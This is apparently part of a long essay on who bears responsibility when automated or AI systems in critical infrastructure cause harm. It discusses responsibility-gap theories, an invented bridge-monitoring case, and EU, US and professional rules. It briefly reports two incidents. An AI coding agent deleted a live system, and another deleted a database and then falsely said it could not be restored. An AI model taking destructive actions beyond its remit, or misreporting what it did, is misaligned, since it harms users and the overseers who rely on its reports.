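| Being morally to blame | A fault, by someone who could have acted better | A manager who knew that gauges were coming loose and cancelled the checks |
| Having to explain oneself | A part in the harm, and a duty to guard against it | The engineer who approved the reopening |
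| Having to pay | A rule or agreement that assigns the cost | The road authority or its insurer |

The technician may have caused the harm without being to blame for it, having followed the glue maker's instructions exactly. The engineer may also be blameless but still owe the driver an explanation. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* defends this last idea with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the child's parents may demand an answer from the lorry driver, and that he would wrong them by walking away and calling it bad luck. It can be enough for him to say that he took care and could not have stopped.

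Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused a harm they had an obligation to guard against, whether or not they were at fault. Most philosophers don't recognise it as a real form of moral responsibility, and Kiener offers it as the best account of such cases without claiming to prove it. But even someone who rejects the theory can see that explaining oneself is different from accepting blame. People who confuse the four senses may look for a culprit when the injured driver needs money or an account of what happened.

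### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be held responsible, because a machine made the choice. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the classic argument that such gaps exist. It begins with ordinary machines, whose operators are responsible while the machines work as specified and whose makers are responsible when they don't. If someone burns down a house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Instructions matter because they give operators control over a machine by telling them what it will do.

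Matthias thinks that machines which learn in use disrupt this arrangement. He imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Some mistakes are also unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try actions that turn out badly. The cooling software BCOOLER experimented in this way.

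The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over a particular output of a learned system.
3. The machine cannot be to blame.
4. When such an output does harm, therefore, nobody is to blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or change its moral practices and laws. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides later writers into three groups. Fatalists think nothing can close the responsibility gap, deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it, and a group in between proposes new practices.

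### Whether deploying the machine is enough for blame

Critics reply that people control whether to install a learned system, where to use it and within what limits. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the toss but has to answer for relying on it. Similarly, the owner of the invented bridge knows that the software will close a sound bridge three or four times a year, though not on which nights.

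Matthias anticipated this reply, writing that a statistic about how often lifts perform well does not rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But blame rarely requires foreseeing the particular error. A haulage manager who cancels brake inspections cannot know which lorry will crash, but can foresee the kind of harm and roughly how likely it is, which seems enough for blame. Matthias himself accepts that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings.

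Even if the bridge owner tested the software thoroughly and set sensible limits, harm may still come from a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. Installing the software was then not a mistake, so it gives no grounds for blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this but deny that it leaves a responsibility gap, because they consider such a harm blameless. Where a harm is not blameless, they argue, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who let the machine pose too great a risk.

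One of Matthias's examples supports them. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. If that is acceptable here, defenders of the gap need to explain why it is unacceptable for a vehicle that learns. They might say that the owner of a learned system profits from a risk that falls on other people, which is a good reason for the owner to pay but doesn't show that anybody is to blame.

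In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and say it distracts from "control gaps", where an agent's causal control doesn't match the moral control it should have or emulate. For example, software has a control gap if it can close a road but cannot recognise that a flooded village has no other way out. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap, in its case with two concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

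How much control people have also depends on the software. Hong Kong's scheduling engine lists the rule behind each job it refuses, so anyone can find out why. BCOOLER, which its engineers retrained every day, is much closer to Matthias's lift. But the facility managers had agreed on 59 limits on its settings. Although BCOOLER chose each setting, they controlled the range, so they can reasonably answer for harm from any setting within it.

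### Organisations and many hands

Few writers dispute that current machines cannot be to blame. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that because software that only optimises can bear no responsibility, the people who design, deploy and operate it must bear all the responsibility, and so calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". That doesn't follow, because Matthias's argument for the gap also relies on the machine being blameless. Showing that a person is to blame requires identifying a duty they failed to perform. The paper gives operators a duty to verify the machine's output, but they can hardly be at fault when they have no means of verifying it.

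A better objection is that the claim "nobody is responsible" may overlook organisations. Suppose ten inspectors each report one loose gauge, and the road authority has given no one the job of reading the reports together. No inspector knew enough to see the pattern, but the authority had all the information and could have acted on it, so it seems reasonable to blame the authority. But blaming the organisation could become a way to excuse the manager who chose not to fill the post.

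*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap reduces either to this question of collective agency or to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no individual seems responsible for it. The Carmont derailment, in which a contractor, record-keepers and inspectors all played a part, fits the second description and involved no AI.

Even the way people combine their votes can create a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines this gap as an outcome for which no participant is counterfactually responsible, roughly meaning that none of them could have prevented it by acting differently. Suppose closing the bridge requires two officers to vote yes, and both vote no. Neither could have closed it alone, so by this test neither is responsible for leaving it open. If one yes vote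 were enough, either officer could have closed it, and both would be responsible.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) is among recent works arguing that AI makes matters worse. It gives three reasons: many people contribute to what a system does, the system acts faster than anyone can intervene, and existing laws and norms were written for human decisions. Its main example is Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service in December 2025. Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but had never extended this rule to AI agents.

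Somebody could have narrowed the permissions or extended the approval rule before the failure, as Medsker and Virmani's own analysis implies. Their claim that no human could have prevented it is true only of the last few moments. The incident is therefore weak evidence that nobody was responsible. It more strongly suggests that a company can describe its own choices about permissions as one engineer's mistake.

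*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a different problem, an AI system that keeps running after its owner has gone. Bridges and power grids nearly always have an owner, but their software supplier may go out of business. The owner could then be relying on a model that no one left can explain or repair.

Kiener argues instead that AI produces an *abundance* of responsibility. He imagines a self-driving car that speeds up because Carol's software mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, then skids and crashes because its owner, Dan, has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither cause alone would have led to the crash. Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash, since one person's involvement does not reduce the other's duty to explain. With dozens of contributors, however, it is impractical to make everyone answer and arbitrary to pick out a few.

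### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person can become a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike that part, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

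One of Elish's cases is set in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two workers at the plant were trying to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally stopped the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as planned, and the backup system started. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The backup water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

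The operators also had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and overrode the automatic safety system by shutting off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the coverage neglected other people with at least as much control. Designers had left out the indicators the operators needed. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems, but still contrasted good equipment with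 "human failures" in its report.

Elish says this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way organisations define a working system can guarantee that the person is at fault. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A road authority could create the same problem by writing "the engineer verifies every proposal" into its procedures. Any bad proposal that got through would be the engineer's failure by definition, even if the engineer had no way to verify it.

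Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it shows that the pattern occurs, but not how often. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The operators had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

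Blame can also shift over time. Another of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American coverage focused on the pilots. In May 2026, a French appeal court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus is contesting the finding.

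### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent both problems, so that someone is responsible and has real control. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported it without agreeing on what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

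*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts they depend on. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A bridge monitor could similarly learn to detect cold instead of damage if all its recordings of damage came from cold months. A good track record would not rule this out, so engineers would have to ask whether the alarm would go off for a failing deck in July and stay silent for an intact one in January.

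*Tracing* means that the system's action leads back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the bridge software's developers know that it relies on a single gauge for each span, but regard safety as the road authority's job. The engineer on call accepts that safety is their job, but thinks the software compares several gauges. None of them understands both, so the system fails the tracing condition.

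On this account, having a person approve each action is not enough for control and may not be necessary. A relay that trips a power line in a tenth of a second could satisfy both conditions if the engineers who chose its setting understood what it would do and accepted responsibility for it.

A person can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. Operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and designers should make this reasonably easy to check. An engineer who joins the on-call rota knowing that the laptop shows only one gauge therefore has some responsibility for what follows, though less if they objected and managers ignored them.

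A system can meet both conditions without being good. Somebody still has to decide whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. If an owner cares only about avoiding traffic jams, software that keeps a dangerous bridge open might track the owner's reasons perfectly, and the owner would be both in control and to blame.

### Four cases

#### An engineer approves bad advice in forty seconds

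The engineer had 15 minutes to answer the proposal to reopen the bridge and took 40 seconds. Taking longer might not have helped, because everything on the laptop depended on the loose gauge. The engineer is to blame only if a competent colleague would have noticed that the reading was suspiciously steady, or would have refused to decide without an inspection.

The engineer deserves little blame under Matthias's principle that responsibility shrinks with control. Elish's work suggests that the forty seconds would still make the headlines. Kiener would have the engineer, the technician, the developers and the managers all answer to the injured driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for someone who knew that the proposal depended on one gauge.

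The engineer's earlier approvals matter too. Suppose managers had seen 200 of them, each also made in forty seconds, and never objected. The one that ended in an injury was no more careless than the rest. If forty seconds was too short, the managers share the blame for accepting it.

#### An engineer overrides good advice

On another night, the software recommends keeping the bridge closed. The engineer drives there, examines the deck, finds nothing wrong and reopens the road. The recommendation was correct, and the deck fails the following afternoon.

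There is no responsibility gap here, because a person made the choice and knew the risk. But the engineer is not necessarily to blame. On the earlier figures, about one reopening in 840 will be of a bridge due to fail that day. The owner accepted this risk by letting the engineer reopen the bridge. Punishing the engineer for the one bad result, after benefiting from hundreds of good ones, would be unfair unless the inspection was careless.

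This engineer is also easy to blame, because the records show that the machine was right and the engineer was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island were similarly easy to blame, although their instruments had given misleading readings. The engineer at the bridge had better evidence and more freedom to act, and so has more to explain.

#### The machine closes the bridge and an ambulance is delayed

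The software closes a structurally sound bridge by itself. An ambulance has to take a 20-minute detour, and the patient dies. Nobody approved the closure, and nobody could have predicted it that night, so this is the closest of the four cases to Matthias's gap.

But the owner did foresee this kind of harm, because the £200,000 estimate for a day's closure included longer ambulance journeys. If the owner weighed that harm honestly and made sure that ambulance crews would hear of a closure at once, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could say that no one was to blame for the death. Kiener would still want the owner and the developers to answer to the family.

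However, the owner might have overlooked the simple precaution of giving ambulance controllers a way to lift the barrier. On the same figures, the chance that the bridge fails during the one minute an ambulance needs to cross is about 1 in 150,000, even after an alarm. A person at the barrier who was told that a patient was dying would probably have let the ambulance through, but the software did not take such emergencies into account. If the owner never considered this precaution, the owner is at least partly to blame for the death.

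#### An engineer correctly completes the wrong job

Scheduling software sends an engineer to check a gauge on the north span of a bridge. The engineer does the work correctly, but the loose gauge is on the south span. When the deck fails a week later, the engineer's name is on the last completed work order.

This engineer had no bad advice to reject and no reason to suspect the order. Whether anyone is to blame depends on how the mistake arose. If a clerk entered the wrong span, it was an ordinary human error. If a machine-learning model ranked the north span as more urgent, Matthias would see a possible responsibility gap, and his critics would ask who decided to rely on the model without inspecting a sample of the equipment it had ranked as safe.

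Kiener's test is hard to apply here because it covers people who caused or contributed to a harm. This engineer did nothing to the south span, and Kiener sets aside the question of responsibility for omissions. Most people would probably say the engineer should tell an inquiry what happened but owes the victims no apology.

### Where the theories disagree

These writers disagree most clearly about the delayed ambulance. Matthias thinks something is missing when a machine's choice kills someone and nobody is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think nothing need be missing if the risk was acceptable. Kiener thinks people need an answer, which many people can give, and that blame should follow only if the answers reveal a fault.

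These positions lead to different remedies. Matthias's argument calls for new moral or legal practices, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would focus on making the machine safe enough. Kiener's approach requires a fair way to choose who answers, and Elish would first examine who besides the operator had control. Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace part of the dispute to much older disagreements about what responsibility is, and say that researchers often talk past each other because they leave their assumptions unstated.

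An owner can divide responsibility fairly without settling these questions, because Matthias, Elish, Kiener, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven all object to blaming people for what they could not control.

### A fair division

The table applies that principle to the invented bridge.

| Person or organisation | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | The design, and what customers learn about its weaknesses | Failing to disclose that each estimate depends on one gauge |
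| Road authority's senior managers | Whether to use the software, how many staff to employ, and how long they get for reviews | Asking for a verdict in 15 minutes when an inspection takes two hours |
| Named owner of each operating limit | The alarm threshold, or the longest automatic closure | Whether the limit was reasonable, and whether they reviewed it |
| Keeper of the equipment register | Which gauges and spans the scheduler includes | Missing or incorrect entries |
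| Engineer on call | Their own inspection and decision | How well they used the time and information they had |

#### Named owners

Naming an owner for each operating limit would help with Kiener's dilemma about whom to single out as responsible. He argues that suitably placed people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, so that others can hold them answerable without choosing arbitrarily. If the head of structures signs for the alarm threshold before the software goes live, people will know whom to ask when it proves too high.

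The person who signs for the threshold has to have the power to change it. A junior analyst who needs three managers' consent to do so would just take the blame for a decision others control. A simple test is whether the named person could tighten the threshold or switch off the automatic closure today. The owner also has to reassign the role when that person leaves, or the person listed as responsible will soon be someone who works elsewhere.

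The same test applies to approvers. *Responsible AI in Structural Engineering* (2025) uses eight fictional cases to explore problems such as conflicts between AI recommendations and engineers' judgement, and its proposed framework includes human-in-the-loop oversight. Medsker and Virmani warn that required approval often shields the organisation from liability. They want the system itself to enforce a person's refusal, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a policy document.

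#### Records of advice and reasons

Records can make blame less fair if they record people's actions in more detail than the machine's. A log that includes the engineer's forty seconds but not what was on the screen will make the engineer look worse than the software. The log should also show who set each limit, when they set it, and what they knew about its risks.

Medsker and Virmani want systems to record the actual commands and data at the time, because an explanation an AI gives afterwards may be false. In 2025, for example, an AI coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a customer's database and then told him that he could not restore it, but he restored it himself.

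#### Protection for reasoned overrides

To reduce the pressure to approve, the road authority could promise not to discipline anyone whose decision a competent colleague would find reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The promise should cover both approvals and overrides. It should not cover an engineer who hid evidence or falsely claimed to have inspected a deck.

This protection must not leave the injured driver without an explanation or compensation. The engineer can still explain the decision to the driver, and the named owner of the limit can explain why the software was allowed to propose reopening based on one gauge. The road authority can pay without waiting for proof that an employee was at fault. If compensation depended on such proof, the driver's lawyers would have a strong reason to look for someone to blame, and the engineer would be the easiest to find.

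## What law, regulators and professional rules require

No general law in the European Union or the United States prohibits an owner from letting software close a bridge or dispatch a generator. Lawmakers have instead put duties on the makers and users of certain AI systems, and some regulators license people to operate dangerous equipment. When something goes wrong, courts decide whether anyone was careless.

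### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and civil aviation are not on this list, but AI in their equipment can come under separate product laws.

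The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience has no safety function, but its owner still has to assess whether its failure would endanger people or property.

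The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view and require the software to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. They list six ways of doing so: detecting danger, detecting a need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, and supervising another safety system. The software's user must also be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The guidelines exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production because other laws cover them.

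The draft dates from May, two months before the new definition, so the final version may differ. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 23 June as the end of the consultation.

#### The bridge system as controller and as adviser

Suppose the invented bridge is in an EU country and belongs to a road authority that the country has identified as critical. If the software lowers the barriers by itself, it is almost certainly high-risk. The draft's examples of safety functions include triggering a safe stop when conditions become dangerous.

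If the software only advises, the answer is less clear. The European Commission's general principle is that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use, and that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person's approval. In an example close to the invented case, the Commission classes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because if the system failed, people could be on the bridge when it collapsed. By that reasoning, an alarm that the duty officer relies on to close the road is also high-risk.

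Other examples in the draft are hard to reconcile with each other, or with the principle that human involvement makes no difference. Predictive maintenance for roads is not classed as high-risk because it is one precaution among several. A tool that warns a grid control centre of coming outages is not high-risk either, partly because it does not act by itself and only gives operators more options. But a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk.

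Perhaps the best way to apply them is to ask what else would catch the danger. Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure. If the road authority relies on the alarm alone, the software is probably high-risk. If a separate switch closes the road when the deck sags, and engineers inspect the bridge every week, the supplier could argue that the software is only an extra precaution. Counting backups is reasonable, but this switch would close the road too late to replace the software's warning.

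An owner can also change a system's legal class after buying it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a user who gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market. A road authority that bought software for planning maintenance and then connected it to the barriers could take on these duties without having the design documents needed to meet them.

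Scheduling software could also be high-risk because the Act separately lists systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. That category would probably include software that gave the hardest jobs to the engineers with the fastest past times, but probably not software that schedules jobs by priority, location and track access, as Hong Kong's does.

#### What Article 14 demands

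Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
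- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain biometric identification systems. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The bridge's owner could therefore choose any of the five alarm settings.

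The proposal to reopen the bridge would probably still breach Article 14, because an engineer who sees only the loose gauge's readings cannot tell that they are abnormal. The stop function is also a problem, because switching off the software does not put the bridge in a safe state. The supplier and the owner therefore have to agree beforehand what the barriers do when the software stops.

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

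| | Provider (the software supplier) | Deployer (the road authority) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, tests the system, writes technical documentation and instructions, and assesses whether it complies | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| During use | Monitors performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months, and suspends use if it presents a risk |

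Providers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A provider could therefore decide that one gauge per span was enough for effective oversight, and perhaps nobody would question that decision until after an accident.

#### Postponed dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

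Systems already in use on the new date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, the exemption also covers later units of the same design. A private motorway company could install a bridge monitor in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and never have to meet Article 14. This gives suppliers a reason not to improve an old design, even when they know how. If engineers retrain a model every day, as BCOOLER's did, it may also be hard to say whether its design is still the same.

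### The cybersecurity agencies' guidance

While the European duties are on hold, the most specific official advice on AI in control systems comes from nine security agencies in seven countries. CISA, the American infrastructure security agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following the guidance is voluntary.

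The agencies tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment where no human is in the loop. They are most cautious about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They consider prediction models more suitable for use near the equipment, for example to detect faults in a local controller. They place language models mainly in business networks, where the models work on data exported from the plant.

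For systems that do act, they recommend safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person can intervene, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want staff to learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they use AI, owners should set thresholds at which control returns to a system without it, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. Google and Trane did much the same with their cooling plants. The agencies also advise owners to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of true ones, which was the crucial step in the bridge calculation.

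The agencies write that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." The sentence does not identify which humans. They also ask owners to define the roles of the AI manufacturer, equipment supplier, integrator and operator, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an accident. They suggest contracts that require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, and that let the operator switch off AI features.

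Much of the guidance is sound, but the agencies set no minimum time for a review and no target for how many errors a reviewer should catch. An owner could therefore follow it by giving an engineer fifteen minutes for the review.

### California's approval bill

California's legislature considered making human approval compulsory. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), which tracks the bill, shows how its scope shrank. The bill began as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. A later version would have required human approval and fined organisations that failed to report harmful AI incidents. The July 2025 version dropped the reporting duty and applied only to state agencies.

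Under that version, a person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system, they could have reviewed its actions periodically instead. The bill did not define "substantially disruptive" and left the judgement to the agency's own employees, so an agency that found approval inconvenient could have avoided it fairly easily.

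The California Senate voted 37–0 to pass SB 833, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a set of "commonsense safeguards" in his office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. But an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which ended its chances in that two-year session.

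The bill would have suited some decisions better than others. If a California state agency had owned the invented bridge, the bill would have required approval to close it as well as to reopen it. Traffic would have kept crossing if nobody answered the alarm at ten to three. On the earlier figures, leaving the road open during a two-hour review costs about £62,000 more per alarm than closing it first. The bill's exception might not have helped, because it depended on disruption to the AI system, not danger to the public. A better law could let a machine take reversible protective action without approval, and require approval to undo it.

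### Two sectors that license the operator

#### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear regulations focus on who operates the reactor. With limited exceptions, such as supervised trainees, only a licensed operator may work the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Candidates for a licence take a written examination and an operating test, and licensed operators requalify regularly.

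These rules govern people. Reactors have also long had automatic controls, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews as part of the plant's design. An AI controller would have to pass a similar review. In an emergency, the law lets a licensed senior operator approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers the financial years 2023 to 2027, includes a provisional scale of AI autonomy.

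| NRC level | Who decides | Closest setting for the bridge alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI plays no part | None |
| 1, insight | People, with a machine's assistance | Information only |
| 2, collaboration | People, with a machine's recommendations | Recommendation or approval |
| 3, operation | The machine, under human supervision | Veto, or direct control with notice |
| 4, fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention | Direct control |

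The scale helps the regulator prepare for applications but does not authorize any plant to operate at a given level. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026, so the rules around the scale may be changing and a plant owner would need to check the current text.

#### Electricity in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory grid standards, which require companies to staff certain control room positions with NERC-certified operators. These operators can instruct power stations and other companies to act, and the companies must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. A power station's owner therefore cannot refuse just because its own optimisation software recommends something else.

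Relays still disconnect lines and customers without a certified operator's approval. Protection systems also shut reactors down automatically, and people decide when to restart them. In both sectors, regulators accept fast protective action by machines whose rules engineers can test, and make qualified people responsible for the decisions that follow. The bridge figures also support this division. Aviation adopted a similar arrangement after the Überlingen collision, by telling pilots exactly when the machine's order takes precedence.

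#### Bright lines for industrial control

A bright-line rule is one that people can apply without weighing the circumstances, such as the rule that an unlicensed person may not work a reactor's controls. The International Society of Automation wants "bright-line criteria" of this kind for industrial AI. CISA and its partners come close to setting such a rule when they advise against using language models for safety decisions.

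Rules based on the type of technology are easy to apply, but they match the danger only roughly. A small prediction model that opens a dam's gates could kill people, while a language model that summarises maintenance notes for an engineer probably won't. Regulators could instead base the rules on what the software can do. For example, they could forbid any learned system to take an action that people cannot reverse within ten minutes, unless a separate fixed rule also permits it. This restriction would allow the ten-minute red light on the bridge and forbid automatic reopening, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at the wiring.

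### The professional engineer's duty

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who sign and seal plans to show that they accept responsibility for them. An engineer may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*, which the model law for state licensing boards defines as direct control and personal supervision.

An engineer who seals a design is responsible for it even when somebody else did the detailed work. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people, after a steel fabricator had changed how they hung from the roof. The engineers argued that their profession customarily left such connections to the fabricator. A Missouri appeal court rejected this argument in 1988 and upheld the loss of their licences. An engineer who seals a design that software produced would be unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

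#### Tool or product

In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) compares pairs of cases with the same physical design but different records. In one pair, two engineers use machine learning to design identical steel connections. One checks the results by hand where possible, sets conservative limits elsewhere, and explains why whenever they override the software. The other copies the results from a supplier's website, makes a few spot checks, and cites the supplier's claim of 95% reliability.

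Naser argues that a court would judge the first engineer by the standard of a competent professional. The second might be accused of "plan stamping", meaning sealing work without exercising judgement. A claimant could also argue that the design was a defective product, for which the supplier and engineer might be liable without proof of carelessness. These are thought experiments, not decided cases, so courts may rule differently. Good records can also make an engineer's checks look more thorough than they were.

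The first engineer's method would be difficult to use on the invented bridge. An engineer can calculate the forces in a steel connection but has no formula for checking what a learned model infers from patterns of sound, and so would have to rely on independent measurements and cautious limits.

Another of Naser's cases applies better to the bridge. Sensors in an office building produce a daily index of structural risk. Staff must evacuate if the index exceeds 0.85, and must consult the engineer if it exceeds 0.65 while there is a large event or heavy equipment in the building. Moving furniture keeps pushing the index to between 0.66 and 0.68, so the owner asks for a higher consultation threshold. The engineer studies three months of data and raises it to 0.70, but only for rises that last less than a day, and still requires staff to call about special events.

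In one version, the engineer records all this in a formal revision of the monitoring rules. In the other, the engineer emails the new figure. Four months later, equipment at a conference pushes the index to 0.68. Staff who have the formal rules call the engineer, while staff who have the email do nothing.

Choosing the threshold for a bridge alarm is engineering work, even though the duty officer who closes the bridge at night does not seal engineering plans and may not be an engineer. If an engineer raises the threshold to stop false alarms caused by contractors' drilling, the engineer's professional duty covers every night afterwards when the software gives no alarm.

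#### When reliance on software is negligent

American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula to decide whether a party was negligent. Under it, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than *P* × *L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to AI.

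The road authority decided to fit only one strain gauge to each span. On the earlier figures, a true alarm comes about once in 29 years. Suppose a loose gauge leads the engineer to reopen a failing bridge in one of every 20 true alarms. The annual probability of this is about 0.17%, and with a loss of £100 million, *P* × *L* is about £170,000 a year. If a second gauge costs £5,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent by this formula, provided the authority could have foreseen that gauges come loose.

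The engineer who approved the reopening from home might also be at fault. An inspection would have kept the road closed for another two hours, at a cost of about £17,000. That cost is worth paying if the inspection has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of preventing a collapse. Given the alarm, the chance of failure was nearly 1 in 100. Even if inspections miss one failing deck in ten, skipping this one would have made sense only if the strain's return to normal had cut that chance about fiftyfold. An engineer who was free to wait should therefore have waited. If managers insisted on an answer within 15 minutes, they were responsible for allowing time for an inspection, and most of the fault is theirs.

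The injured lorry driver may find it hard to prove any of this, because the evidence is inside the software. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. As Htin explains, a court must presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the victim shows that the link is likely. The supplier can then produce evidence to the contrary.

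### The Wivenhoe Dam case

Courts have decided whether engineers gave enough weight to a model's forecasts. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores drinking water and holds back floods. In January 2011, after days of heavy rain, the lake rose so high that the engineers had to release very large flows to protect the dam. The releases added to a flood that damaged thousands of homes and businesses.

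More than 6,500 people joined a class action against Seqwater, which owned the dam; SunWater, another water company; and the State of Queensland. Between them, the three defendants employed the four flood engineers. The claimants argued that the engineers should have released more water earlier to make room for the coming rain.

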